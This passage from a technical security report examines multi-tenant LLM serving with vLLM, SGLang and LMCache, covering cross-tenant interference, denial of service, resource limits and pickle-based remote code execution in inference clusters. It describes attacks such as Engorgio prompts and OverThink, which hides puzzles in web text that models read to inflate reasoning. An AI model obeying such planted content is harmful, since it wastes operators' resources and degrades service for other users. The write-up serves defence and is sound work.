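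The insurer could use such a fault to spoil the law firm's answers, but not to choose what they say. Zhao and colleagues tried three unrelated trigger texts, and the corrupted answers were bit-for-bit identical. This result also weakens the case that the fault discloses anything. The paper describes one symptom as a value copied from another request, but the 63 comes entirely from numbers in the victim's own problem. Brachfeld reports that in some cases one user's private prompt appeared in another's session, but Zhao and colleagues do not demonstrate this in their experiments, and they describe what they evaluated as interference, not targeted data theft.

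It isn't certain that this is a vulnerability. The fault is recorded as CVE-2026-7141, and GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) shows that the record was marked as disputed on 25 August. An unnamed third party suggests that the fault is a harmless effect of rounding. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. vLLM groups requests according to when they arrive, and groups of different sizes may use GPU routines that add in different orders. This effect is real, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that vLLM and SGLang give varying answers even when set to always pick the most likely token.

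Some evidence suggests that rounding isn't the cause. The answers stayed stable when the second request was ordinary, and rounding mostly matters when two tokens are nearly tied, a case GRIEF's replay check is designed to filter out. But the trigger request may have produced groups of a different size from those in the comparison runs, so the experiment doesn't completely rule out rounding.

In a separate bug report of similar behaviour, the reporter saw up to seven different answers in 20 runs, according to parasol-aser, a developer who proposed a fix on GitHub. The answers still varied with `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`, a setting meant to remove the effect of grouping. The developer blames leftover block numbers in a table that vLLM does not clear between requests. This makes a real bookkeeping fault look more likely than rounding alone as the cause of CVE-2026-7141, but does not prove it.

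Operators can't yet patch the problem with confidence. AjAnubolu (2026), in *Zero recycled KV cache blocks for FullAttention models*, proposed clearing cache blocks before vLLM reuses them. The change was still pending in mid-May, and according to the current CVE record, it did not fix the fault. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) still listed the flaw as disputed in late October, with a low severity score of 2.9. Salts are unlikely to help, because the bug AjAnubolu tried to fix occurs without prefix caching. Operators can turn on the batch-invariant setting and compare answers to the same prompts when the server is idle and when it is busy; any differences that remain are worth reporting as a bug.

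### One client that stops everyone else

The evidence that a tenant can stall others is much clearer. Zhao and colleagues ran eight ordinary clients against vLLM, then added one attacker who repeatedly sent the same valid request, one at a time.

| | Before | During the attack (47 minutes) | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests that got a first token | 3,618 | 16 | 3,552 |
| Median wait for the first token | 12.1 milliseconds | 18.8 seconds | 12.2 milliseconds |

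The median of 18.8 seconds understates the harm because it covers only the 16 requests that got an answer. After those, no ordinary client received anything until the attack stopped. The server reported no errors and kept working on the attacker's requests.

The attacker's request created extra CPU work at every step, and the operating system repeatedly paused the engine's main loop, leaving the GPU idle during the pauses. vLLM's scheduler is part of that loop, so it couldn't correct the delay. When requests wait behind an ordinary long job, by contrast, the GPU is busy and the scheduler can still divide GPU time more fairly. An alarm triggered only by errors or high GPU use would miss this attack, so the firm should measure how long ordinary requests wait for their first token.

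Zhao and colleagues withheld the attack's exact parameters, but the caption to their graph calls it "multi-completion interference". This suggests requests for many alternative answers at once, so capping the number of answers per request would be sensible. The slowdown might be smaller with a large model, because each GPU step takes longer and CPU work makes up a smaller share of the total time.

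### Valid requests that crash the server

GRIEF found a crash in SGLang after about two minutes of testing. The crash required a burst of requests that mixed the base model with two LoRA adapters while the KV cache was nearly full. The scheduler's list of active adapters then stopped matching the adapters that were actually loaded, and the process shut down. Replaying the sequence crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds.

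SGLang accepts any one of these requests alone without trouble. The crash comes some time after the requests that cause it, so the log shows normal answers until then. An investigator would need to know which requests overlapped, and the access log described earlier shows this only if it includes start and end times. This fault does not affect servers without adapters.

vLLM has had a similar one. Before version 0.24.0, a certain combination of valid requests could crash the engine if the server used speculative decoding, a technique in which the server guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. NVD's *CVE-2026-54234* traces the crash to an invalid token number that the engine produced and then fed back to itself. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* adds that every client loses service until the worker restarts, and describes the attack as coming through the gRPC interface, which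 checks no keys.

### Separate servers, or a monitor between vLLM and the GPU

The defences differ in which of these problems they address.

| Defence | Timing attacks between tenants | Corrupted answers | Stalls and crashes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One salt per tenant | Prevents them | No effect | No effect | Each tenant's first use of a shared prefix |
| One vLLM instance per tenant | Prevents them | Confines them to the tenant who causes them | Confines them to the tenant who causes them | A full copy of the model per tenant |
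| GIFT | Makes no claim | Should block those caused by another user's data | No effect | Up to 4.1% of throughput on vLLM |

Running a separate instance for each tenant is the only complete protection. Each instance has its own engine, batches and KV cache, so the insurer's requests never share these with the law firm's. For the example firm, that means 32 GPUs instead of 16, and each set will be partly idle when its customer sends few requests. A firm with a small model could give each tenant one GPU, or a partition of one, at a fraction of that price. A company with thousands of small customers couldn't afford separate instances for all of them, but it could put the few with the most sensitive data on their own servers.

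GIFT is a research system that tries to keep tenants apart on a shared server, even if an attacker has taken over vLLM. To show what such an attacker could do, Shi, Wang and colleagues (*Here is a GIFT*, 2026) used an old flaw to run their own code in vLLM. They changed the function that finds each request's cache blocks so that it always returned the first user's blocks. Two users then sent greetings as Alice and Bob, and both got a reply addressed to Alice.

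To prevent this, GIFT puts a small trusted program, the monitor, between vLLM and the GPU. Users encrypt their tokens with their own keys, and vLLM schedules requests without being able to read the tokens. The monitor decrypts the tokens just before they go to the GPU and records which user owns each region of GPU memory. Before starting any GPU routine, it checks precomputed rules for how that routine moves data, and blocks the routine if it would mix two users' data. Answers leave the GPU encrypted with their owner's key.

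Shi and colleagues measured throughput losses of up to 4.1% on vLLM and 2.3% on DistServe, another serving system. A stricter version, GIFT-CC, also protects users from the cloud provider with hardware that encrypts memory. It reduced throughput by up to 6.7% in the ordinary tests and 10.7% with speculative decoding, mostly because of the hardware itself.

Those figures probably leave out a larger overhead. GIFT adds a random number to each token before encrypting it, so identical prompts look different to vLLM, which would then find no matching blocks. This would close the timing leak but also remove the benefit of prefix caching. Shi and colleagues don't list prefix caching among the optimisations they turned on for their tests.

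GIFT is also not designed to prevent timing leaks, denial of service or wrong results. Shi and colleagues assume that users will notice badly degraded answers, but a reader who didn't already know the total would have no reason to doubt the 63 outfits. The monitor should still catch such an error if it came from another user's leftover data, because it checks who owns the memory, but it would not catch one caused by rounding. People still have to write part of each routine's rules by hand, so keeping GIFT compatible with a project that changes as fast as vLLM would need steady maintenance.

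### What encrypted answers give away

None of these defences hides the size or timing of packets between a customer and the gateway, and neither does TLS, although it encrypts the text. When a server streams an answer one token at a time, each packet's size reveals roughly how many characters the token has, and the gaps between packets show how fast the model was generating tokens. An internet provider or someone on the same office network might be able to observe this without an account on the server.

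In 2025, Microsoft researchers demonstrated an attack of this kind, called Whisper Leak. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timings of encrypted answers and could often tell whether a conversation was about a chosen sensitive topic. The attack does not recover the text, but it could still be serious for a law firm, where the fact that somebody is asking about a certain kind of crime may be confidential. OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to each streamed piece, which disguises the sizes but not the timing.

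The example firm's nginx configuration turns buffering off so that answers appear word by word, but this also shows an eavesdropper the size and timing of each piece most clearly. The firm could send several tokens at a time and pad each piece to a fixed size. For its most sensitive work, the law firm could ask for complete answers instead of streamed ones. An eavesdropper would then learn only the total length and how long the answer took, but the lawyers couldn't start reading until the whole answer arrived.

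## How can a client exhaust the server, and which limits prevent it?

The attacker in Zhao and colleagues' paper starved the other clients with an unusual kind of request. A client can also exhaust a server with ordinary requests that need more memory or computation than the GPUs can provide. How much each request needs depends mostly on its length.

### The memory that one request takes

In the earlier example with 32 layers, each token took 131,072 bytes of KV cache. By the same formula, a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and two-byte numbers needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or 320 KiB. A conversation that fills a 131,072-token context takes 40 GiB.

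A model of this shape has roughly 70 billion parameters, so its weights take 140 gigabytes. Suppose it runs on four 80-gigabyte GPUs. According to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, vLLM uses 90% of GPU memory by default, which is 288 gigabytes here. That leaves 148 gigabytes after the weights, enough for about 450,000 tokens (somewhat fewer in practice, because the calculations need working space). The cache can hold 450 conversations of 1,000 tokens, but only three of full length.

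A limit of ten requests per minute would therefore let a client ask for anywhere from 3 to 430 gigabytes of cache, and the upper figure is nearly three times what the server has. Computation grows faster than memory as prompts get longer. During prefill the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a prompt 100 times as long takes more than 100 times the work.

### Charging by the token

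A token bucket limits the amount of work instead of the number of requests. Each customer has a bucket that holds up to *B* tokens and refills at *r* tokens per second. When a request arrives, the gateway does the following:

1. It adds the tokens that have accumulated since the last update, up to the maximum *B*.
2. It works out the most the request could use, which is the prompt length plus the maximum length of the answer.
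3. If the bucket holds that many tokens, the gateway subtracts them and forwards the request. Otherwise it refuses with status code 429 (too many requests).
4. When the answer ends, it refunds the output tokens that the model did not produce.

The gateway has to deduct tokens from a client's allowance before running a request, because nobody knows how long the answer will be. If it deducted them afterwards, a client could start a hundred long requests before the first deduction. The example firm can bill from the token counts in its logs, but those counts come too late to prevent this.

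Suppose the firm gives each customer a bucket of 200,000 tokens that refills at 2,000 per second, and both customers send one request every six seconds. The law firm's prompts have 1,000 tokens, and its answers are limited to 500 tokens but use only 300. Each request takes 1,500 tokens from the bucket and later returns the 200 it didn't use. The bucket can regain up to 12,000 tokens between requests, so it is always full when the next one arrives.

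The insurer sends prompts of 60,000 tokens, with answers of at most 4,000 that actually take 1,000. Each request costs 64,000 tokens and gets 3,000 back. If every answer finishes before the next request arrives, the insurer's first minute goes like this:

| Seconds | Tokens in the bucket on arrival | Decision | Tokens after the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | Accept | 139,000 |
| 6 | 151,000 | Accept | 90,000 |
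| 12 | 102,000 | Accept | 41,000 |
| 18 | 53,000 | Refuse | 53,000 |
| 24 | 65,000 | Accept | 4,000 |
| 30 to 48 | 16,000, rising to 52,000 | Refuse all four | 52,000 |
| 54 | 64,000 | Accept | 3,000 |

The gateway accepts five of the insurer's ten requests in the first minute and about two per minute after that. With a limit of ten requests per minute, it would accept every request from both customers, although the insurer asks for 47 times as many tokens as the law firm.

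A customer with nothing in progress can use at most *B* + *r* × *t* tokens over the next *t* seconds, or 7.4 million in an hour with these settings. The bucket has to be at least as large as the longest request the firm wants to allow, because the gateway would always refuse a longer one.

The gateway also has to calculate the charge correctly. If a client sets no maximum, vLLM lets the answer run to the end of the context, so the gateway should insert one. The chat interface accepts this maximum under two names, `max_tokens` and `max_completion_tokens`. If the gateway reads one and vLLM applies the other, the result is the same kind of mismatch as in the `Host` header flaw. The charge also has to include images, because they count towards the prompt.

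A token bucket does not limit how long a request occupies memory. A prompt of 100,000 tokens takes about 33 gigabytes on the four-GPU server. At 30 tokens per second, generating an answer of 100 tokens occupies that memory for a few seconds, while generating one of 10,000 tokens occupies it for more than five minutes. The gateway therefore also needs to limit how many tokens each customer can have in progress at once. The cache has room for 450,000 tokens, so a cap of 200,000 per customer would stop any one customer from filling it.

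### One request that becomes thousands

A client can request several answers to one prompt by setting the `n` parameter. vLLM rejects values above `VLLM_MAX_N_SEQUENCES`, which is 16,384 by default. At 1,000 tokens per answer, one request at that limit would produce 16 million tokens. vLLM's suggested limit for public servers is 64 or 128. Even generating 128 answers of 1,000 tokens at the same time takes about 42 gigabytes of cache on the model above, almost as much as a full-length conversation. Most chat customers need only one answer, so the example firm can set the limit to 1. If it allowed more, the gateway would have to multiply the output charge by `n`.

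The limit on `n` does not stop a client from multiplying work by sending a list of prompts in one request to the older `/v1/completions` endpoint. *CVE-2026-73559* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains that vLLM put no limit on the list's length and created a separate engine request for each prompt. The flaw affected versions from 0.19.0 until the fix in 0.26.0. The example firm's proxy forwards only the chat path, so its customers could not have exploited the flaw.

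Some requests take a lot of computation that token counts don't measure. A client can ask vLLM to make the answer match a regular expression, a pattern that describes permitted text, and certain patterns take an extremely long time to process. The vulnerability tracker of the Linux distribution NixOS describes such a flaw in one of vLLM's optional components for structured output, which set no time limit on preparing the pattern. The pattern may be only a few dozen characters long, so a token bucket would deduct almost nothing for it. The firm's gateway can remove the regular expression field from requests or accept only approved patterns.

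### Small files that need a lot of memory

Images and audio travel in compressed form, and the server has to expand them before the model can use them. A large image in a single colour compresses to almost nothing, so a limit on file size says little about the memory it will need. vLLM has separate limits for the size on arrival and the size after decoding:

| Setting | Default | What it limits |
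|---|---|---|
| `VLLM_MAX_MEDIA_DOWNLOAD_SIZE_MB` | 256 MB | One download from a web address |
| `VLLM_MAX_IMAGE_PIXELS` | 178,956,970 | One image after decoding |
| `VLLM_MAX_AUDIO_CLIP_FILESIZE_MB` | 25 MB | One compressed audio file |
| `VLLM_MAX_AUDIO_DECODE_DURATION_S` | 600 seconds | The length of the audio |
| `VLLM_MAX_AUDIO_DECODE_BYTES` | 256 MiB | The audio after decoding |
| `VLLM_MAX_EMBED_DECODE_BYTES` | 2 GiB | Embeddings after expansion |

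Setting any of these to 0 turns the limit off.

A server needs more than one limit on audio input. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-54233* (2026) describes a 25 MB Opus file that expanded to about 14.9 GB, or roughly 21 hours of sound at 48,000 samples per second. The file passed vLLM's file-size check, and vLLM did not check the decoded size until version 0.23.1rc0. A limit on duration alone would not have been enough either, because software calculates duration by dividing the number of samples by the sample rate in the file's header. An attacker can write a false, very high rate there to make a long recording look short, so vLLM also counts the decoded bytes.

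A server also has to check an upload's size before reading the whole file into memory. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55646*, vLLM versions 0.22.0 and 0.23.0 read an entire audio upload into memory before comparing its size with the 25 MB limit. A client could exhaust the memory with a file that vLLM would then reject. A proxy that limits the size of request bodies prevents this in any version.

A limit on one input format may not cover another. vLLM normally takes 32 frames from a video, but clients could also send a video as a list of JPEG images. According to NixOS, versions before 0.19.0 decoded every image in such a list, even if there were thousands.

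By default, vLLM accepts images of up to 179 million pixels, and the project estimates that an image of that size takes about 680 megabytes. The limit applies to each image separately, so ten such images in one request would take about 6.8 gigabytes. A scanned A4 page at 600 dots per inch has about 35 million pixels, so the example firm could lower the limit to 40 million without affecting the law firm's contracts. It could also use `--limit-mm-per-prompt` to cap the number of images per request.

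### How a few hundred bytes can fill the server's memory

Prompt embeddings allow the most extreme expansion of a small request in memory. The flaw described earlier involved a sparse tensor with invalid positions, but a valid one can also exhaust the server, because the client sets its dimensions. A client could send a tensor with one million rows, 100,000 columns and a single non-zero value in a few hundred bytes. When the server converts this to an ordinary tensor, it needs space for all 100 billion numbers, including the zeros, which takes 200 gigabytes at two bytes each.

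vLLM now works out the full size from the declared dimensions and refuses anything over 2 GiB before it allocates the memory. That is exactly the space needed for 131,072 tokens at 8,192 two-byte numbers each, so a full-length prompt for many 70-billion-parameter models still fits. Twenty such requests at once would need 40 GiB, however, and the limit applies to each payload separately.

NixOS lists a flaw that let an invalid tensor past the check for invalid positions despite the earlier fix, apparently when vLLM processed several items at the same time. Version 0.26.0 fixed it. Red Hat warns operators to enable prompt embeddings only for trusted users, because a tensor of the wrong shape may crash the engine.

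### CVE-2026-116177: a model that changed the image limit

Pillow, the Python library that vLLM uses to open images, protects against oversized images with a limit stored in a single variable, `Image.MAX_IMAGE_PIXELS`, which applies to the whole process. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, reports that vLLM's code for the Nemotron-VL family of models changed this variable when it started. After that, an image could use unlimited memory, and a caller needed no key to send one. The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.5 and affects versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x.

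That range probably makes the flaw look more widespread than it is. The flawed code belongs to the Nemotron-VL model family, so a server that runs a different model should never execute it. Operators who run Nemotron-VL need vLLM 0.25.0 or later. Red Hat's vLLM 0.18.0 is within the affected range.

Ferris wrote on 26 October 2026 that vLLM had patched the flaw that week, but the fix must be older, because vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* was available by the end of August. Operators who kept up with releases were therefore safe about two months before the report. An operator who waited for a CVE before upgrading would have stayed exposed during those months.

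The MiMo flaw also came from one model's code bypassing a protection that the rest of vLLM shared. Operators can check for this by testing the limits with the model they run. For the image limit, they can send a test server a blank image slightly over the maximum and confirm that vLLM refuses it.

### Making the model write for longer

A client can ask for a long answer. vLLM also accepts a request field, `ignore_eos`, which makes the model continue past its end marker until it reaches the length limit. Benchmarks use it to get answers of equal length. Ordinary customers don't need it, so the gateway should remove it from requests, along with `min_tokens`, which sets a minimum length.

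Some prompts can also do this without any special field. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, used the weights of 13 open models to compute prompts that made the models keep writing. The answers were roughly 2 to 13 times as long as normal and usually came close to the length limit. The attacker needs the model's weights, which anyone can download in the example firm's case.

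Attackers can also slow down reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, by giving them extra problems to work on. In *OverThink* (2025), Kumar, Roh and colleagues hid puzzles in web text that the models read while answering questions. The models worked on the puzzles too and still gave suitable answers, with a slowdown of up to 18-fold on one set of questions and up to 46-fold on another. The models tested, such as OpenAI's o1, are now old, so the effect on current models may differ.

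A cap on output tokens limits the length of the responses that both attacks can produce. An operator can set one for all requests in vLLM by putting `max_new_tokens` in the model's generation settings. The cap works well for ordinary chat, where 4,096 tokens is usually enough. A reasoning model may need tens of thousands, and a cap that high lets an attacker generate far more tokens per request.

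In the puzzle attack, if the law firm's software adds a web page with a hidden puzzle to its prompts, the extra tokens come out of the firm's bucket, even though someone else planted the puzzle. The bucket protects the insurer, but the server may refuse the law firm's own requests. An alert for answers much longer than a customer's usual ones would help the firm notice the attack.

### What the proxy can limit, and what only the engine can

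The proxy is the right place to enforce quotas, limit body size, and remove risky fields, because it can identify which customer sent a request and receives it before vLLM allocates any memory for it. nginx rejects bodies over 1 MB by default. The firm will have to raise that limit for customers who send images inside their requests, but 20 MB should be enough.

The path allowlist also helps prevent exhaustion, because it can block vulnerable endpoints that chat customers don't need. One is LMDeploy's `/distserve/connection_warmup`, through which anyone could exhaust the proxy's memory without a key, according to OffSeq's *Threat Radar* (2026), an online list of security threats. Others are vLLM's "derender" endpoints, which turn token numbers supplied by the client back into text. Until version 0.26.0, they did this before any of the length limits applied, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-71486*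 (2026).

The setting `proxy_read_timeout 300s` in the earlier nginx configuration limits the gap between two pieces of a response, not the total time. A streamed answer that produces one token per second could run for hours without reaching it. People often expect the time-out to limit the total time, but for streamed answers the output cap does this.

nginx cannot count tokens on its own, but the small program that adds each customer's cache salt can also manage the buckets and remove fields.

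The engine has to choose which request to run next and which to preempt, because only the engine tracks how much cache is free. `--max-model-len` limits the length of one conversation, and `--max-num-seqs` limits how many sequences run at once while the rest wait. `--max-num-batched-tokens` limits the tokens in each step, and therefore the size of the chunks vLLM splits a long prompt into.

If the cache still fills up, vLLM preempts a running request. It frees the request's blocks, returns the request to the queue and later recomputes the freed data. By default, it first preempts the request that arrived last. A few long requests from the insurer can therefore keep their memory while vLLM preempts the law firm's newer, shorter ones, and the recomputation adds to the load. vLLM reports the number of preemptions in `/metrics`, and a sudden rise probably means that the limits are too loose.

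A fair scheduler would count the tokens each customer has received and serve the one with the fewest next. By default, vLLM serves requests in the order they arrive. In the example, it could not count tokens per customer anyway, because nginx replaces both customers' keys with the same one. An operator can switch vLLM to priority order, which uses a `priority` number in each request. Clients can set this number themselves, so the gateway must overwrite it to stop them from raising their own priority.

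For the example firm, the engine's limits could look like this:

```bash
VLLM_MAX_N_SEQUENCES=1 \
VLLM_MAX_IMAGE_PIXELS=40000000 \
VLLM_MAX_MEDIA_DOWNLOAD_SIZE_MB=20 \
vllm serve MODEL \
  --max-model-len 131072 \
  --max-num-seqs 64 \
  --limit-mm-per-prompt '{"image": 8}' \
  --override-generation-config '{"max_new_tokens": 4096}'
```

These go with the media settings given earlier. The right value for `--max-num-seqs` depends on the model and the GPUs, so the firm should find it with a load test. None of these settings protects against a call to `/pause`.

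### Many accounts, and work that is merely expensive

Quotas apply per account, so one person can get around them by opening many accounts. Someone with 100 free accounts, each allowed 2,000 tokens per second, can request 200,000 tokens per second without exceeding any account's quota. The example firm avoids this problem because its two customers are under contract. A service with open registration could give new accounts very small quotas, require a payment method, and put all unpaid accounts under one shared limit. The shared limit is the most dependable because it works even if the service can't tell which accounts belong to the same person. Its drawback is that an attacker who uses it up also shuts out honest new users.

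Limits also do not separate legitimate work from abuse. An insurer that summarises 100,000-token claim files all day puts the same load on the GPUs as an attacker who sends 100,000 tokens of nonsense. Charging by the token discourages the attacker, unless they are using a stolen key. The firm can, however, keep its customers' combined quotas within what the GPUs can deliver. If the quotas exceed that capacity, legitimate traffic alone can overload the server on a busy day, and the firm has to decide beforehand whose requests it will refuse first.

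## Who can send messages to the engine from inside the cluster?

When the example firm's two nodes work on an answer together, they exchange messages over connections that require no key and bypass the gateway, so its limits don't apply. Someone who controls another machine in the data centre may be able to send such messages too. In several inference servers, an attacker could run code on a GPU host by sending a single message.

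### What travels between the nodes

| Traffic | What usually carries it | When a deployment needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Control messages, such as which requests to run next | ZMQ | When the engine runs as several processes |
| Tensors (arrays of numbers), such as one layer's results | torch.distributed, the part of PyTorch that connects processes | When a model spans several GPUs |
| KV cache | A connector such as LMCache or Mooncake | When prefill and decoding run on separate machines, or servers share a cache |
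| Commands that start and manage workers | Ray, a framework for running Python on many machines | When the operator chooses Ray |

The tensors and the KV cache come directly from customers' prompts, so copying them is information disclosure and changing them is tampering. The control messages can be less revealing. Before version 0.8.5, the primary node in a multi-node vLLM deployment opened a ZMQ socket (a connection point for other programs) that anyone on the network could connect to (CVE-2025-30202). OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) explains that anyone who connected received the same broadcasts as the other nodes, but these only described the tensors, which travelled separately. An attacker could still slow or block the broadcasts by opening many connections and never reading from them.

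### Ports that listen everywhere

vLLM describes all communication between nodes as insecure by default and tells operators to put the nodes on an isolated network. Much of this comes from PyTorch, whose developers built torch.distributed for internal use only. It sends data unencrypted, accepts connections from anywhere, and leaves out authorization for the sake of speed.

This also affects operators with a single machine. vLLM uses torch.distributed even on one host, and its processes may find each other through a TCPStore, a small server that holds shared settings. By default, a TCPStore listens on every network interface, which normally means the loopback interface, one for the internal network and perhaps one for the internet. An operator could therefore restrict vLLM's API to the loopback address and still have a port open to other machines.

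vLLM's `--kv-ip` option was supposed to keep KV cache transfers through PyNcclPipe on a private network, but PyTorch used the address only for outgoing connections, and its TCPStore still listened on all network interfaces. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026), PyTorch's developers said this was intentional when they received a private report. vLLM 0.8.5 works around this by binding the socket to the chosen address. The flaw, CVE-2025-47277, allowed remote code execution and has a severity score of 9.8, though it affected only PyNcclPipe with vLLM's old V0 engine.

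Operators should check which ports are open instead of relying on the configuration. On Linux, `sudo ss -ltnp` lists every listening TCP port with its address and program. An entry for `0.0.0.0` or `[::]` means the program listens on all interfaces. A port scan from another machine shows whether the firewall blocks the port.

### How reading a message can run code

An open port can lead to code execution when the program behind it uses unsafe deserialization, which means rebuilding objects from received bytes in a format that can run code. One such format is Python's pickle, which can turn almost any Python object into bytes to send to another process, using one line of code. According to CERT/CC, a pickle contains both data and instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python executes those instructions while reading it. An attacker can write instructions that start a program of their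 choice.

Checking an object's type after unpickling it is too late, because any hostile code has already run. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* describes this flaw in LMDeploy's code for running prefill and decoding on separate machines. The code unpickled each message and then checked whether the result was the expected type of request. JSON avoids the problem because it can hold only plain data such as text, numbers and lists.

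Some code uses pickle without naming it. For example, `recv_pyobj()` in ZMQ's Python library receives a message and unpickles it in one step. This is convenient between two processes on one machine, but on a network socket it lets anyone who can reach the socket run code.

### ShadowMQ: one mistake in six projects

Lumelsky (2025), in *ShadowMQ*, traced this mistake through much of the open-source inference software. In 2024, Lumelsky's team at Oligo Security noticed `recv_pyobj()` on an unauthenticated socket in Meta's Llama Stack, then looked for the same pattern elsewhere. Developers had copied whole files between projects. SGLang's vulnerable file was marked in its opening comment as adapted from vLLM, and Modular's Max Server borrowed from both.

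| Project | CVE | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Left the old engine unpatched; the new default engine was unaffected |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added message authentication |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format |
| SGLang | None listed | Incomplete fixes |
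| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research system | None listed | No fix |

Not every installation of these programs was open to attack. According to GitLab's *Modular Max Serve has Unsafe Deserialization vulnerability*, the Modular flaw affects only servers with an experimental KV cache feature turned on. Severity scores were also unreliable. The Hacker News (2025) lists scores of both 6.3 and 9.3 for the Llama Stack flaw, so a firm that patches only critical flaws could have treated it as urgent or left it for months, depending on which score it saw.

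Lumelsky also found thousands of ZMQ sockets on the public internet by searching for the bytes that ZMQ sends when a connection opens. Some clearly belonged to production inference servers. The count doesn't establish how many were vulnerable, because many other kinds of software use ZMQ and the opening bytes don't show whether a program uses pickle.

### Should vLLM have fixed its old engine?

Lumelsky lists vLLM's flaw as fixed, but vLLM's maintainers had decided not to fix it. It was in V0, the engine that vLLM used before the current V1. The secondary nodes connected to a socket on the primary node and unpickled whatever came back. The advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2026), gives the maintainers' reasons:

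- V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and V1 did not have the flaw.
- A fix would have required invasive changes.
- The flaw affected only deployments that used tensor parallelism across several hosts, which the maintainers thought uncommon.

They advised anyone with such a deployment to use a secure network.

The direction of the connection supports the maintainers' decision. The secondary nodes connected out to the primary, so an outsider couldn't send them a message directly. The attacker had to take over the primary node or impersonate it, for example with ARP poisoning, which redirects traffic on a local network. The maintainers were probably also right that few deployments were affected, because most operators keep tensor parallelism within one machine. The example firm would have been vulnerable only if it had split individual layers across both nodes.

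The advice to isolate the network is less convincing. Isolation makes ARP poisoning much harder, but it doesn't help once an attacker controls the primary node, because the other nodes have to accept its messages. According to the advisory, an attacker could use the flaw to spread from the primary node to the rest of the deployment. Operators who still depended on V0 had no patch for that case.

The flaw's severity depended on the rest of the cluster. An attacker on the primary node could already read every prompt and answer. Taking over the other nodes would also expose their files and credentials, but in a Ray cluster the attacker could have run code there anyway. Leaving V0 unpatched was therefore defensible while users moved to V1. OSV lists 0.10.0 as the first unaffected version, so both Red Hat images mentioned earlier (0.13.0 and 0.18.0) are unaffected. A scanner that checks only version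 numbers will still flag 0.8 and 0.9 installations that run V1.

The maintainers took a similar position on another pickle report, about the function `recv_object()`. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-568* (2026) gives it a score of 9.8 but includes their objection that vLLM never uses the function in the way described, so it is dangerous only if someone else's code connects it to a network. That is a good objection to the score, but it would not have excused the PyNcclPipe flaw, where the port was open even though operators had followed the documentation.

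### The same flaw in newer code

Developers either kept adding pickle to network sockets after Lumelsky's report or had already added it in places nobody had checked. The table covers flaws published in 2026. The SGLang information comes from CERT/CC and, for the later patch, Action1's *CVE-2026-14890*. NVD's *CVE-2026-26220* covers LightLLM, another inference server.

| Server | CVE | Feature that must be on | Fix |
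|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | CVE-2026-3059 | Multimodal generation | 0.5.10 |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-3060 | Encoding images and other media on separate machines | 0.5.10 |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-7301 | Multimodal generation | None when the flaw became public in May |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-14890 | Backup for expert parallelism, which spreads parts of a model over GPUs | None at first; a patch followed |
| LightLLM | CVE-2026-26220 | Prefill and decoding on separate machines | Affects 1.1.0 and earlier |
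| LMDeploy | CVE-2026-76850 | Prefill and decoding on separate machines | 0.16.0 |

These flaws are all in optional features, so a firm that doesn't need a feature can avoid its risk by leaving it off. The two SGLang flaws in multimodal generation also show that one patch may not fix every flaw in a feature. Version 0.5.10 fixed one socket, and two months later CERT/CC described a flaw in another socket in the same feature, which listened on all interfaces by default.

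LMDeploy let the caller choose which peer the server took its messages from. An attacker might therefore get the server to connect out to a hostile machine. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections would not prevent this.

### LMCache: from disclosure to fix

LMCache stores KV cache outside the GPU so that several inference servers can reuse it. In its multiprocess mode, it runs as a separate server that vLLM's workers reach over ZMQ, on port 5555 by default. JFrog, a software-security company, disclosed on 7 October 2026 that anyone who could connect to this port could run code with one message. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains that the server unpickled part of the message while reading it, before checking its type. The flaw, CVE-2026-105192, has a severity score of 9.8.

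By default, the port accepted connections only from the same machine. But LMCache's Kubernetes example opened it on every interface, so an operator who copied the example exposed the port to the network. The official container images also ran LMCache as root, so the attacker's code would have had full rights inside the container.

No fix existed when JFrog published, but by 16 October LMCache had fixed the flaw in version 0.5.6. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), this version replaces pickle with MessagePack (msgpack) and accepts only a fixed list of data types. The example deployments now bind to the local machine, and the containers no longer run as root. Because the message format has changed, operators should plan to upgrade the cache server and its workers together.

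The vulnerable code first appeared in LMCache 0.3.9 in October 2025, a month before Lumelsky's report, and stayed there for a year while other projects were fixing the same mistake.

Operators should still keep port 5555 private after upgrading. The published list of changes doesn't mention authentication, and a safer format alone does not stop a stranger from requesting cached data. The day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user filed six more reports about LMCache, including claims that callers could read other tenants' cached data without logging in. As of 7 October, the maintainers had not confirmed any of the six reports.

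The connection between vLLM and LMCache also had a smaller flaw. Before vLLM 0.30.0, a malformed `cache_salt` in one client's request could crash an engine that used LMCache's multiprocess mode. The example firm's gateway program would have prevented this by replacing any salt a customer sends with its own.

Avoiding pickle does not make a connector safe. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-103764* (2026) records a critical flaw in Mooncake, which also moves KV cache between machines. Mooncake uses a memory address from an untrusted source. OSV's *CVE-2025-29783* (2025) describes an earlier pickle flaw that allowed remote code execution in vLLM deployments using Mooncake. vLLM 0.8.0 fixed it.

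### Anyone who can use Ray can run code

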